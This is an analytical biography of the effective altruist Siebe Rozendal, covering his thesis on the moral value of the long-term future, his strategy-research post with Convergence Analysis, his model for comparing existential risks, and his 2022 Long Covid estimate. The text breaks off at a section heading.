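# Siebe Rozendal: career, research and public views

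## Studies and career, from Groningen to EA Netherlands

Siebe Rozendal is a Dutch effective altruist who worked on existential risk strategy in 2019 and later became community director of EA Netherlands, the country's national effective altruism organisation. He studied innovation management, studied philosophy at the University of Groningen, and worked for a time at a research institute in Potsdam, Germany. Nearly all of his writing appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two public discussion sites. The public record of his career is thin, and he is the only source for parts of it.

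### The ideas behind the work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its members apply this mainly to their donations, careers and projects. Because money and working hours are limited, they also ask which problems to address first. Research that compares problems in this way is called cause prioritization or global priorities research. In a 2019 post on the EA Forum, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson noted that people in the movement use these names interchangeably for two rather different tasks. The first is comparing whole causes, such as farm animal welfare and the survival of humanity, which overlaps heavily with ethics, and the second is comparing options within one cause, which has more to do with strategy.

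Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In his MA thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) sets out a stronger version, on which the long-term future should be humanity's primary concern. Two claims support it. The first is that the future could be enormous. The universe may stay habitable for up to 100 trillion years, which at Earth's present population and with 100-year lifespans comes to about 7 sextillion (7 × 10²¹) lives. The second is that people alive now can affect how that future goes, for instance through the climate, the design of new technologies or the risk of extinction. A third premise, that creating new lives is good if they are sufficiently worth living, strengthens the case, though Rozendal thinks the first two are enough.

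Rozendal starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and the "permanent and drastic failure" of intelligent life to realise its potential. He objects that some disasters should count even if they leave a small chance of recovery, such as a stable totalitarian regime with advanced technology. He therefore turns to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. This definition includes such cases, but it has the odd consequence that preventing existential catastrophes is good by definition, which leaves open only whether human extinction is one of them.

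Most people who work on the subject assume that it is. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives one reason: humans have a significantly higher capacity for well-being than the other species now on Earth, so their disappearance would plausibly be a massive loss even from an impartial point of view. Rozendal examined this assumption in his thesis.

### Studies and the thesis

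The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, hosted Rozendal in the summer of 2019. CSER wrote in its profile of him that he had an MSc in Strategic Innovation Management and was finishing an MA in Philosophy at Groningen, but it did not name the university for the MSc. His MA track was the philosophy of a specific discipline, in his case strategic innovation management, the subject of his MSc.

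*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-term Future*, Rozendal's thesis, is public and dated 31 October 2019, a month after his Cambridge stay ended. His supervisors were Ryan Doody of Groningen and, as second supervisor, Simon Beard of Cambridge, who also worked with him at CSER. The thesis alone shows only that he submitted it, but according to a short biography on Effective Thesis, a website that presents the work, he wrote on longtermist ethics and moral uncertainty and then graduated from Groningen.

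Rozendal asked whether reducing the risk of human extinction is valuable, given that the future might contain more suffering than happiness. To answer this, he used expected moral value. To calculate it, one multiplies the value that each moral theory assigns to each possible future by the probability of that future and by one's degree of belief in that theory, then adds up the results. The list of futures must cover every possibility without overlaps for the sum to make sense, and Rozendal divides them into four sets according to the welfare they contain.

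The method is hard to apply because moral theories do not share a unit of value, so it is unclear how to weigh a gain on one theory against a loss on another. Very large populations make this worse. Under Totalism, the value of a future is its total well-being, which grows without limit as the population grows. Unbounded theories like this tend to outweigh any theory on which value levels off. What Rozendal calls Asymmetric Views, which give suffering more weight than happiness, are also unbounded. The values they produce can be enormous, and for many futures they are negative, so the gap between the two verdicts grows with the size of the future. What the future will contain is also uncertain, and Rozendal concludes that any overall estimate is fragile.

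Rozendal thought there was little "option value" in having humanity survive first and decide later, when it is wiser. He later shared that part of the thesis separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. There he credits the arguments to earlier writers and to people at the EA Foundation. He also advises against reading the whole thesis unless one plans to work on a closely related topic.

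His own answer is that the things that could cause extinction, such as a war or a pandemic, could also cause a disaster that humanity survives. He argues that we should expect the survivors' future to be worse than it would have been without the disaster. Preventing such disasters could then be good even if the future as a whole is bad.

A little algebra (not Rozendal's own) makes the condition exact. Count extinction as zero. Let V be the expected value of the future without the catastrophe, W its expected value after a catastrophe that humanity survives, and e the chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction. Preventing the catastrophe then gains

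eV + (1 − e)(V − W).

Suppose the future is bad, with V at −10, and worse after a catastrophe, with W at −12. If one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction, preventing a catastrophe gains −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so it is worth doing. If half of them do, prevention gains −5 + 1 = −4, so it is harmful. With these numbers, prevention becomes harmful when the chance of extinction rises above one in six. This matches Rozendal's conclusion that the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how one divides one's belief between Totalism and Asymmetric Views and on how likely global catastrophes are to lead to extinction.

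For anyone who expects a bad future, then, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the empirical claim that W is lower than V. This claim is plausible but hard to establish, since survivors might also rebuild with more care. Rozendal came to see this as a weakness, writing in his note for Effective Thesis that the empirical arguments "are actually not so strong, even though they decide the conclusion", and that he had to make the formal setup so narrow that it became much less useful. He still thought the thesis had made a point missing from the literature at the time, that the expected value of the long-term future is not necessarily positive. He was tentatively more hopeful than people who expect a bad future, and he remained sceptical of views that focus on suffering.

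### Convergence Analysis and Cambridge, 2019

Before finishing his thesis, Rozendal held two short research positions. The first was at Convergence Analysis, then a new organisation for research on existential risk strategy. In 2019 he, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson published a post arguing for such research, partly to explain why Convergence existed. According to the post, Rozendal wrote it "as a Research Assistant for Convergence", Shovelain provided many of the ideas and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. In the comments, Rozendal called the collaboration "only temporary" and described a stay at CSER as his next project, which puts his work at Convergence before July 2019. The exact dates and terms of that work (paid or unpaid, full-time or part-time) are not public.

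This is his only documented research assistantship. It could count as global priorities research if the term is used broadly, but the post concerns choices within existential risk reduction, which it treats as a single cause, and does not compare that cause with others.

The second position, at CSER, is much better documented. CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including those from engineered pathogens, environmental damage and AI. It also advises policymakers and tries to build the academic field. Its profile of Rozendal lists him as a visiting researcher from July to September 2019, working on a model for comparing extinction risks. Before he started, however, Rozendal had described the position as that of a "summer research intern".

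Rozendal's titles of "intern" and "visiting researcher" at CSER almost certainly describe the same job. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from September 2019, announced the centre's "first internship scheme, with four Summer Visitors", and further down listed Rozendal among "four interns". A few months later, the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* called the same people "four visiting researchers" under the heading "Summer Visitors / Interns". CSER evidently used the terms interchangeably. "Visiting researcher" is accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking he was an established academic on leave from another university.

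The later report credits him with one output from the visit, a "useful report" on eight uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk. He published it on the EA Forum under the name Siebe and noted at the end that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had sponsored his stay. BERI is a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, largely by helping university researchers. The text of a 2023 grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, describes BERI's university programme as offering services that are difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. Sponsoring a student's summer at Cambridge would fit that role. CSER's entries on Rozendal do not name a funder, so the evidence for the sponsorship is his own acknowledgement, and neither the amount nor what it paid for is known.

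### Potsdam

According to the Effective Thesis biography, Rozendal began work after graduating on precaution in science and innovation at the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies (IASS) in Potsdam. *Workshop on Reconciling Precaution and Innovation* (Palsberg, Gram and colleagues, 2021), an information package from the Danish Board of Technology, supports this by listing him as a contributor affiliated with the IASS.

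The workshop was part of RECIPES, an EU-funded research project on the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should anticipate and prevent hazards to health and the environment. European regulators rely on the principle when they approve products and processes, and people have long disputed whether it holds back innovation. The project looked for ways to reconcile precaution with innovation. *Reconciling Innovation and Precaution* (2021), published by the Research Institute for Sustainability, which has since changed its name, reports that the Potsdam researchers presented their findings to the European Commission in March 2021 and that one of the case studies dealt with gene editing.

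Rozendal's own contribution is unclear, as are his job title and his start and end dates. The subject was close to his earlier work, which also concerned what to do about a possible harm before anyone can measure it well. At the time of the biography, he planned to do a doctorate on global catastrophic and existential risks, in a field such as public policy or risk analysis. There is no sign that he began one.

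### EA Netherlands

EA Netherlands is a registered charity that builds and supports the Dutch effective altruism community. It dates its founding to 2017. It began as a group of volunteers and grew into a nonprofit with paid staff. EA Netherlands (2024) reported that it was working with about 50 organisers who ran around 100 events a year, and that nearly 1,000 people had completed its introductory course.

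Much of that growth came in 2022. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, the organisation hired two full-time community builders that year, completions of the introductory programme rose from 45 to 400, and the number of university groups rose from one to 13. A director who served before 2022 would therefore have run a much smaller operation than one who served after it.

It is unclear which side of that line Rozendal falls on. On LessWrong, where he posts as Siebe, he calls himself a former community director of EA Netherlands but gives no dates. The Effective Thesis biography ends with his job in Potsdam and does not mention the directorship, and the workshop package still listed Potsdam as his affiliation in 2021. He therefore probably became director in 2021 or later, though the two jobs could have overlapped. There is also no account of any organising he may have done for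 a local group beforehand.

His duties are also unclear. The title of community director suggests responsibility for local groups, events and courses, but no job description has come to light. The present structure is only a rough guide to the role. A voluntary board recruits and oversees a management team, which EA Netherlands (2026) describes as two co-directors, one of them in post since 2022. In its 2026 advertisement for the other position, EA Netherlands asked for a generalist with "real ownership over programmes, strategy, and operations". A community director in a smaller organisation may have had a narrower job, or may have had to do all of this with less help.

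The organisation's recent notices do not mention Rozendal. This is weak evidence that he did not hold the post, because the former officers they name are mostly board members, and he does not claim to have sat on the board. For now, the only evidence that he held the post is his own statements, which have been consistent.

Rozendal writes that he had to quit because of illness and is now unable to work. He describes his background as philosophy, risk analysis and moral psychology. The philosophy comes from his Groningen degree, and the risk analysis from his work in Cambridge and probably Potsdam. He has no known degree or post in moral psychology. He has continued to write posts and comments, and names AI and American democracy as his main current worries.

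## The case for strategy research, written with Convergence Analysis

In his thesis, Rozendal asked whether people should try to prevent human extinction at all. In the post he wrote at Convergence the same year with Shovelain and Kristoffersson, he took the goal of reducing existential risk as given and asked what kind of research would serve it best. Their answer was strategy research, which they defined as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Shovelain supplied many of the ideas. Strategy research was also Convergence's main work (its donation page uses the term for its core activity), so the authors had a stake in the conclusion.

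### Five classes of research

The authors sort research by how directly it guides action. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what to value, and it provides a high-level goal. A longtermist's goal might be to minimise existential risk, while someone who cares mainly about humans and animals alive today might aim to minimise the suffering of farm animals.

Strategy researchers start from a goal and look for the best plan to reach it. For existential risk, they might work out how to divide money and people among the risks, given how large each one is and how soon it might arrive. Their plan would contain smaller goals, such as reducing the competition to build human-level AI. Tactics researchers then work out how to achieve one of these smaller goals. The authors' example of a tactics question is how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI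 development. Implementation comes next, and can mean anything from lobbying officials to training more researchers.

The authors call values, strategy and tactics the "spine" of research, and two other classes support all three. Informing research studies facts about the world, such as how likely each risk is. Improvement research improves other research, for example by examining how far moral philosophers should rely on intuition. The authors think that facts are of little use without a strategy to fit them into. For example, someone who hears of a better method of gene writing but doesn't know which risks it affects cannot tell what to do about it.

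The authors admit that these borders are loose. They prefer a broad definition that also counts informing or improvement work as strategy research when it serves strategy. This makes it easier for them to find examples of success, and harder for a critic to show that strategy research has failed.

Several related terms were already in use. Strategy research overlaps with cause prioritization within a single cause. "Macrostrategy" was used mostly by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. It seems to have meant the search for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change the value of pursuing a broad aim, such as faster economic growth. The authors place this search at the upper end of strategy research. AI strategy is strategy research focused on existential risk from AI.

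### The argument

According to the authors, strategy research makes most sense once a community roughly knows its goal and is unlikely to change it much on reflection. They think people working on existential risk have reached this point. Rozendal's thesis gives some reason to doubt this, since it made the value of preventing extinction depend on unsettled moral and empirical questions. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the community could still be said to know its goal, but a strategist could not divide money among the risks without knowing whether extinction is one of the things to prevent.

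The next premise is that the field is strategically uncertain, meaning that people in it do not know which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful. To test this, the authors describe the opposite state, strategic clarity. People would then know who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from them, which sequences of actions make good plans and how to rank those plans. They would also know that they had missed no important consideration. In 2019, the authors thought the field had only a basic understanding of each of these.

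They describe this view as widely shared and cite two people who held it, Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that we are unsure even of the sign of many key parameters. The Flynn post they cite appears to be *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, since retitled *(No longer endorsed)*. In its summary, Flynn blames a bottleneck in AI strategy on entangled and badly defined questions, and on institutions' limited capacity to absorb new researchers. The new title does not show which of these claims Flynn no longer endorses.

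The premise is probably true, but it may be too weak to support the conclusion. A reader on LessWrong asked whether the authors had found any field that has strategic clarity. Perhaps none does by their standard, since nobody can be sure they haven't missed something. If every field is strategically uncertain, uncertainty alone is not enough to show that this one should put strategy first.

Research must also be able to reduce the uncertainty with a reasonable amount of resources. The authors point to two past successes, the separate realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, which both changed the field's priorities. They also list open questions whose answers would change priorities again: how existential risk is distributed across its possible causes, when AI might take off, and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. They concede that it is hard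 to predict which attempts will succeed. The premise that research can reduce the uncertainty seems the weakest, because past discoveries don't show that there are still large ones to make.

Finally, the authors argue that acting without a strategy can do lasting harm. People who skip strategy still follow some unstated model, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". If they approach the wrong policymakers, or approach them badly, governments may become less willing to take existential risk seriously. The authors think strategy research is safer because its recommendations are general, which makes them less likely to be wrong, and several steps away from action, which leaves time to catch mistakes. Strategy researchers can also use their own findings to decide whether to continue.

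There are two problems with this. First, each level in the authors' scheme depends on the one above it, so a mistaken strategy can misdirect all the tactics below it. Second, people need feedback to correct themselves. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the lack of feedback as a very hard part of strategic thinking, in contrast to empirical work on the inner workings of AI models. Rozendal made a similar point in the comments on his post, noting that companies can tune their strategies to profit, a clear signal that organisations working on existential risk lack.

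### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues' conclusion is about where the next researcher or dollar should go. To explain when strategy research should give way to other work, they propose a model of how a field matures. In their model, the total value produced at each level of research follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They give reasons for this shape but no equation or data.

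Two constraints slow progress in the early phase. The level above may still be unclear, leading researchers to choose questions that turn out not to matter, and only work at that higher level can fix this. The field also lacks an established way of working. Its problems are vague and tangled, so researchers have to identify the central questions and clarify the concepts. The authors call this disentanglement, and it must be done at the level itself.

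Progress speeds up in the middle phase. Answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions, so more projects produce something of value, and each success tends to raise several new questions worth asking. The authors expect exponential growth in this phase. In the late phase, researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has yet, or belong to the level below, where further work is now more valuable.

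The authors concluded from this that people should "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which they believed was strategy in 2019. They did not want everyone to switch to strategy. Moral philosophers are specialised and may do best to stay where they are, and some work on tactics is useful because it can clear up strategic questions and builds the capacity to act quickly later. The authors also used the model to answer a common complaint that effective altruists talk and research too much and do too little. They replied that research comes first and that action will increase as clarity improves.

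The shape of the curve causes a difficulty that the authors do not discuss, which is that an hour of work adds little value near the start as well as near the end. The value added by the next hour depends on the curve's slope. On the logistic, the simplest S-curve, the slope is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share of the total value already gained. This product is 0.25 at the halfway point, s = 0.5, but only 0.0475 at both s = 0.05 and s = 0.95. Most other S-curves would give a similar result.

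By this measure, an extra hour of work achieves as little in a very young field as in a nearly finished one, so a field's immaturity is not in itself a reason to work on it. The authors also need to argue that early work is worth doing because it brings the steep part of the curve closer. This is reasonable, and people often defend basic research the same way, but it works only if there is enough time left to reach it.

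### When the case weakens

The authors name time as the first of three conditions on their argument. The sooner one expects an event such as human-level AI, the better it is to act on one's current best guess instead of building a strategy from the top down. In 2019 they were very unsure about timelines and reluctant to act as if time were short. Hasty steps, such as raising the alarm without nuance, seemed harmful to them in the long run. They also thought that slower strategies probably had a high expected value, even after discounting for the chance that time would run out.

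Convergence has since changed its view. In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) wrote that timelines to advanced AI had shortened, and planned to look first at scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in under 15 years. A year later, in its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, Convergence wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within five years, and warned that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might then stop being effective. As of December 2026, the evidence for short timelines is stronger because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading labs, though some researchers still expect full automation to take more than a decade.

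AI that can do research also weakens the case in a way the authors did not consider, because later AI work may make some of today's strategy research unnecessary. *Which questions can't we punt*, another EA Forum post, gives a simple rule for dividing work between questions. Suppose the returns to research are logarithmic, so that x units of work on a question of importance w are worth w log x. If p is the probability that later AI work will make the effort redundant, the expected value of one more unit is (1 − p)w/x. Setting this equal across questions makes x proportional to (1 − p)w. A question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should therefore get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

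The 2019 argument for putting strategy before action no longer holds in its original form for AI. Strategy research can still be worthwhile when the answer would change what people do in the next year or two, but there is much less time for slow foundational work.

The second condition is that somebody acts on the findings. Perhaps there is already enough strategic knowledge and too few people willing and able to use it. In that case the money would do more good spent on lobbying, or on giving careful decision-makers more influence. The authors found this hard to assess, and noted that coalitions can take decades to build, which is a reason to start early.

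The third is that other actors do not force early action. If a government is about to adopt a premature national AI policy that would be hard to reverse, someone may have to intervene with incomplete information. The authors believed that some such moves were under way, but that only a few people could urge restraint or limit the damage. A commenter on Flynn's earlier post had described the same pressure, pointing out that AI policymaking was about to increase and that top Chinese officials were already carrying out a long-range national plan.

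### Strategy in public

The authors wanted researchers to do more strategy research and share more of it publicly. They urged researchers to write up their unstated models even when these fell short of academic standards, and asked research organisations to reward them for it. They wanted donors to fund new organisations, expecting that some would fail and a few would make a big difference. They suggested that newcomers could test themselves with an internship or a short post.

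They also saw dangers in strategy research. It can create information hazards, since describing possible catastrophes may give ideas to malicious or careless people. Poor research can confuse the people it should help, or exaggerate the uncertainty so that careful actors hold back while careless ones take the lead.

Wei Dai, who was writing about AI strategy on LessWrong, had heard that people at places like FHI and OpenAI were already discussing it in private documents. He asked whether outsiders should try to join those discussions, push to make them public, or start a parallel public one. He leaned towards a parallel discussion, because different settings produce different blind spots, but wondered whether there were enough people and money and whether the information hazards were manageable. One of the authors, almost certainly Rozendal since he described himself as much less connected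 than the other two, agreed with Dai. He thought that a few researchers with an engaged audience could sustain a public field, and that its benefits outweighed the risks if there was a separate place for hazardous drafts. He added that his understanding of information hazards was limited and that his view might change drastically.

Another commenter thought that public strategy work probably does more harm than good, because good work runs into information hazards and bad work creates confusion. The reply cited Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse as good strategy research that was safe to publish. The critic answered that neither had come out of public discussion, and that a private process can have good public results.

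That distinction seems right. It doesn't weaken the case for more strategy research, but it does count against the advice to post unfinished models, because private review gives someone the chance to catch a hazard. Another critic worried about drawing attention to dangerous subjects but declined to give details in public, so readers of the thread can't judge how strong that objection is.

### Max's challenge and Convergence's later work

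The most searching criticism came from Max, a commenter on the EA Forum. He suspected, though he held the view weakly, that people had already done most of the useful strategy research on existential risk that is possible without data or practical detail. FHI and others had put considerable resources into such work, and if more of it were valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years.

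Max preferred what he called easy wins, most of them informing research, such as better data on AI funding, interviews with US officials about how they understand AI, or an accessible summary of theories about the Industrial Revolution. He was especially doubtful about outside researchers working out from their desks how to divide resources among existential risks. Rozendal replied that this was almost exactly his next project, at CSER, and that he hoped to convince Max.

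The post had warned against "interacting" with the world under strategic uncertainty. Max objected that one can safely learn a great deal by working in a government or interviewing its staff. Rozendal also conceded this point, and said they should have written "affecting" or "changing". With that correction, the danger of acting too early is no longer a reason against going out to gather information, which is much of what Max wanted.

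Kristoffersson was more optimistic than Max. He argued that research had produced the whole idea of existential risk reduction, and that the field needed more work of that type. Max replied that many crucial considerations might remain, but he doubted this kind of research could reliably find them. He pointed out that they were making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but added that foundational research may need time.

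The next few years produced little evidence to settle the question. Kristoffersson and Cheng describe 2017 to 2021 as a period of steady foundational research, when Convergence published "some findings" on the two forums and advised groups such as Lionheart Ventures. They spent 2021 to 2023 building a larger team. They do not name a discovery from those years that changed the field's priorities.

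Convergence Analysis published far more after its relaunch in March 2024. It reported 20 articles that year from a team of nine, on a budget of $950,000. Some of these articles meet the 2019 definition of strategy research. One post set out three "theories of victory" for AI governance: an international moratorium, oversight by a single powerful authority, and faster development of defensive technology. *The Manhattan Trap*, from January 2025, argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence also imply that such a race is extremely dangerous.

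The work with the clearest reported practical effect was more specific. In a document that also asks for donations, Convergence reports that its proposal for national registries of AI models informed a draft US reporting rule, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopted some of its language. It also says its most widely read publication of 2024 was an overview of AI regulation in the US, China and the EU. In the terms of the 2019 post, the registry proposal is closer to tactics research and the overview is informing research, much like Max's easy wins.

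So far, Max's prediction has held up better than Kristoffersson's. Convergence produced useful work, but mostly later than the challenge allowed and mostly of the kind Max had recommended. The evidence is limited, because one small organisation cannot show what a whole type of research can do. A defender of the S-curve model could also reply that the field had matured and that Convergence was right to move down to tactics. But Kristoffersson and Cheng said they changed direction because timelines had shortened.

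Convergence's history since early 2025 is less clear. It expected its money to run out in June of that year and was looking for another $440,000 to last until December. Its largest project at the time was the AGI Social Contract, on how an economy might work after AGI. Deric Cheng, its former governance lead, now runs that project and is research director of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that aims for everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI, according to Cheng's profile.

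## How Rozendal compares existential risks, Long Covid and war

Rozendal hoped to convince Max with a project that CSER described as a high-level model for assessing different human extinction risks, meant to help people prioritise between them. Rozendal does not appear to have published a finished model, but his *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* (2019) lists questions that anyone building one would have to answer.

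The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, gave the post third place and $250 in its forum prize for November 2019. The prize notes praised it as a source of open questions and citations for academics new to the field. Rozendal listed the eight uncertainties in no particular order and warned that they were the ones on his mind, not necessarily the most important.

### The hazard-by-hazard model

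Rozendal defines a hazard as an event that could lead to adverse outcomes, and a risk as the hazard's probability multiplied by its negative consequences. In his account, effective altruists usually considered hazards such as nuclear war, a pandemic, superintelligence or extreme climate change separately, asking how likely each was and then how likely it would be to cause collapse or extinction. He defines collapse as the loss of critical infrastructure and of more than half the world's population.

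One can write his description as a formula. Let h be the chance of the hazard, e the chance that it leads directly to extinction, c the chance that it leads to collapse instead, and r the chance that humanity recovers from the collapse. The existential risk from that hazard is then

h × (e + c(1 − r)).

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 30% chance of causing collapse. If humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse, the existential risk is 0.4%. If that chance is only 50%, the risk is 1.6%, four times as high.

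The chance of recovery therefore matters a great deal, and Rozendal thought nobody had good reason to be confident about it. People who expected recovery mostly argued that survivors would have plenty of time, since the Earth should stay habitable for at least 100 million years and natural hazards are rare. He replied that few people had studied how long survivors would last, how often the climate would suit farming, or whether enough resources would remain to industrialise again. He also doubted that r has a single value, because different catastrophes would leave survivors in different conditions. Many longtermists focus on new technologies because they expect humanity to recover from most other disasters, so being wrong about recovery would affect their priorities.

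The quality of a recovered civilisation was even less certain. It might depend less on fossil fuels, or it might reinvent weapons of mass destruction and go through another dangerous period. Rozendal therefore left open in the post whether survivors would have a worse future, as he had argued in his thesis a month earlier.

### Which catastrophe comes first

Researchers often state an existential risk as a percentage for the next hundred years, assuming that no other catastrophe happens first. Rozendal thought they should lower each estimate to account for the chance that another catastrophe does happen first, and the chance that humanity has by then made itself safe. But he expected the first adjustment to be small. People outside effective altruism had told him that climate change made it pointless to worry about AI. He answered that even a 10% chance of a climate catastrophe by 2050 would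 lower the existential risk from AI after 2050 by only 10%.

A commenter gave a more extreme example, with a 90% chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, if that does not happen, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The total risk is then 99%, but AI contributes only 9 percentage points of it.

Both results follow from one formula. If the earlier catastrophe has probability p, and the later one has probability q provided that the earlier one does not happen, the total risk is

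p + (1 − p)q.

The second term is the later risk's contribution, which the earlier risk reduces by the fraction p. When p is 0.1, the reduction is 10%, whatever q is. When p and q are both 0.9, the later risk contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Rozendal was right that the reduction is small if the earlier catastrophe is unlikely. His 10% also assumes that a climate catastrophe would prevent AI from ever being developed, when it might only delay AI.

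However, the commenter's split of 90 points to 9 is a poor guide to priorities. Removing either the AI risk or the biological risk would leave a 90% risk from the other, so the total would fall from 99% to 90% in both cases. In general, removing the earlier risk, p, raises the chance of survival by p(1 − q), and removing the later risk, q, raises it by q(1 − p), so each risk reduces the benefit of removing the other. For someone who only wants humanity to survive both periods, the order of the hazards affects which one to work on first, but not the value of removing each.

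### Fragility, disruption and the value of the future

The standard model also assumes that only an extreme event could bring down society. Rozendal pointed out that complex systems can look stable and then suddenly fail, as the financial system did in 2008. If society is fragile, making the whole system more resilient would be better than studying hazards one at a time. If it is resilient, minor hazards hardly matter, and even major ones would usually disrupt society without causing it to collapse. A commenter with a paper under review proposed that a certain type of complexity can itself create risk.

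Disruption short of collapse was a separate uncertainty on the list. A nuclear war that humanity survived would still change which countries hold power and how people think about catastrophe. Rozendal argued that if such disruption is much more likely than collapse and has lasting effects, much of the value of preventing catastrophes comes from preventing disruption. This is a good reason to include it in the model, but whether its effects would be good or bad is unclear. His example of a benefit is that the Second World War plausibly contributed to the empowerment of women.

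He also questioned, as he had in his thesis, whether the future is valuable enough to justify the usual emphasis on extinction. He added a new argument about "which world gets saved". Whatever people change to reduce extinction risk also changes the world that survives, so they cannot simply multiply the value of the present trajectory by a higher chance of survival. He remained unsure how civilisation could become invulnerable to such catastrophes, and whether other models would reveal things that the standard one misses.

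Researchers have since made the most progress on fragility, at least conceptually. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies, Sundaram and Mani (2025) of CSER describe a shift from simple causal chains towards the study of connected systems. In one framework they discuss, Arnscheidt and colleagues consider hazards alongside vulnerabilities, the ways damage is amplified, and "latent risk", which becomes active only in certain conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe. Researchers can fit Rozendal's worries about disruption and recovery into this framework, but it does not give them the probabilities.

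Those are still disputed, partly because there is so little data. Sundaram and Mani name only the Black Death and a contested prehistoric population bottleneck as having reached the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of a tenth of humanity. Their definition also includes the possibility of recovery, so it cannot help estimate how likely recovery is.

They criticise the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk as subjective, and contrast his figure of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes this century with one of 1 in 6 from a paper that Mani co-wrote. The two figures can both be right, because the 1 in 6 is for an eruption that could threaten civilisation, while Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe. In Rozendal's terms, the 1 in 6 is the probability of a hazard, and Ord's figure also takes account of its consequences.

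The newer approach is better for finding weak points in food or energy systems. But someone with a fixed budget still has to compare hazards, and the old model remains useful for that as long as its users treat r and the other inputs as very uncertain.

### The Long Covid estimate

In August 2022, Rozendal wrote *Long Covid* for the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for essays on problems that donors might fund. He defined Long Covid as any health effects that last longer than three months and are caused primarily by a COVID infection. He argued that it deserved attention and money from effective altruists.

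Rozendal disclosed at the start that he had Long Covid and was contributing to the Long Covid Research Initiative (LCRI), a new organisation that aimed to solve the condition. He wrote that LCRI could quickly put $50–100 million to good use, and he invited potential funders to contact him. He did not claim to be objective and noted that he had no biomedical background.

Rozendal's main estimate was that 120 million people worldwide had Long Covid in May 2022. He based this on a monthly survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in which 2.2% of the population reported symptoms lasting at least 12 weeks. About a fifth of them said the symptoms limited them a lot. He applied the UK rates to the rest of the world, leaving out China because it had had far fewer infections, and adjusted only for demographics. As a rough check, 2.2% of the 6.5 billion people outside China is 143 million,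 and adjusting for the younger populations of most countries would probably lower that figure.

He gave a 70% interval of 60 to 180 million, which is half to one and a half times the central figure. The interval reflected his doubts about the UK data but not the uncertainty in applying them to countries with different vaccination rates and health care. He thought lower vaccination rates elsewhere would make the true figure higher.

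Other data available at the time varied much more widely. A study of US veterans found that fatigue was only 1.3 percentage points more common six months after infection than in a control group. A Dutch study found at least one symptom in 21.4% of infected people and 8.7% of controls, a difference of 12.7 points. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that nearly one in five infections led to Long Covid, but its estimate had no control group. Rozendal declined to pick a single figure from these studies and used the UK survey as his median, a sensible choice given how much the definitions differed.

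### A forecast that failed

The forecast was much weaker than the estimate. Rozendal calculated that cases had grown by about 10 million a month since the Omicron variant appeared, and he extended that rate to the end of 2023. Starting from 120 million cases in May 2022, this would give about 320 million. He called the model simplistic and said these were not his all-things-considered predictions, but he also described the result as a reasonable median scenario.

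UK cases had been flat for the latest two months. Rozendal left those months out because testing had fallen sharply, and he thought people no longer knew that COVID had caused their symptoms. The implied recovery rates between three and twelve months after infection were another warning sign, since they ranged from −11% to +37%, and a recovery rate can't be negative if the same people are being counted. He suspected that patients were slow to recognise their illness.

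In November 2022 he added a note saying the forecast was wrong. New cases were becoming rarer and milder, and many people were recovering within a year. He now expected the total to stagnate or fall for a while and then grow slowly. He later explained in the comments that the survey had dated people's Long Covid from their first infection even when a reinfection had caused it, so new patients could look like old ones who had never recovered. The ONS's *Prevalence of ongoing symptoms following coronavirus (COVID-19) infection in the UK* (2023) confirms that its duration figures ignored reinfections. Rozendal was less sure why new cases had changed this way, but suggested that fewer people were susceptible and that vaccines and earlier infections gave significant protection.

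UK survey data show roughly how far off the forecast was. In March 2023, the ONS estimated that 2.9% of the population had Long Covid, defined as symptoms lasting more than four weeks. About 92% of these people had first had COVID at least 12 weeks earlier. They made up about 2.7% of the population, compared with the 2.2% that Rozendal had used. That is a rise of roughly a fifth in ten months, while his forecast implied a rise of more than 80%. The comparison is approximate because the ONS had changed how it collected the data.

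### The footballer test

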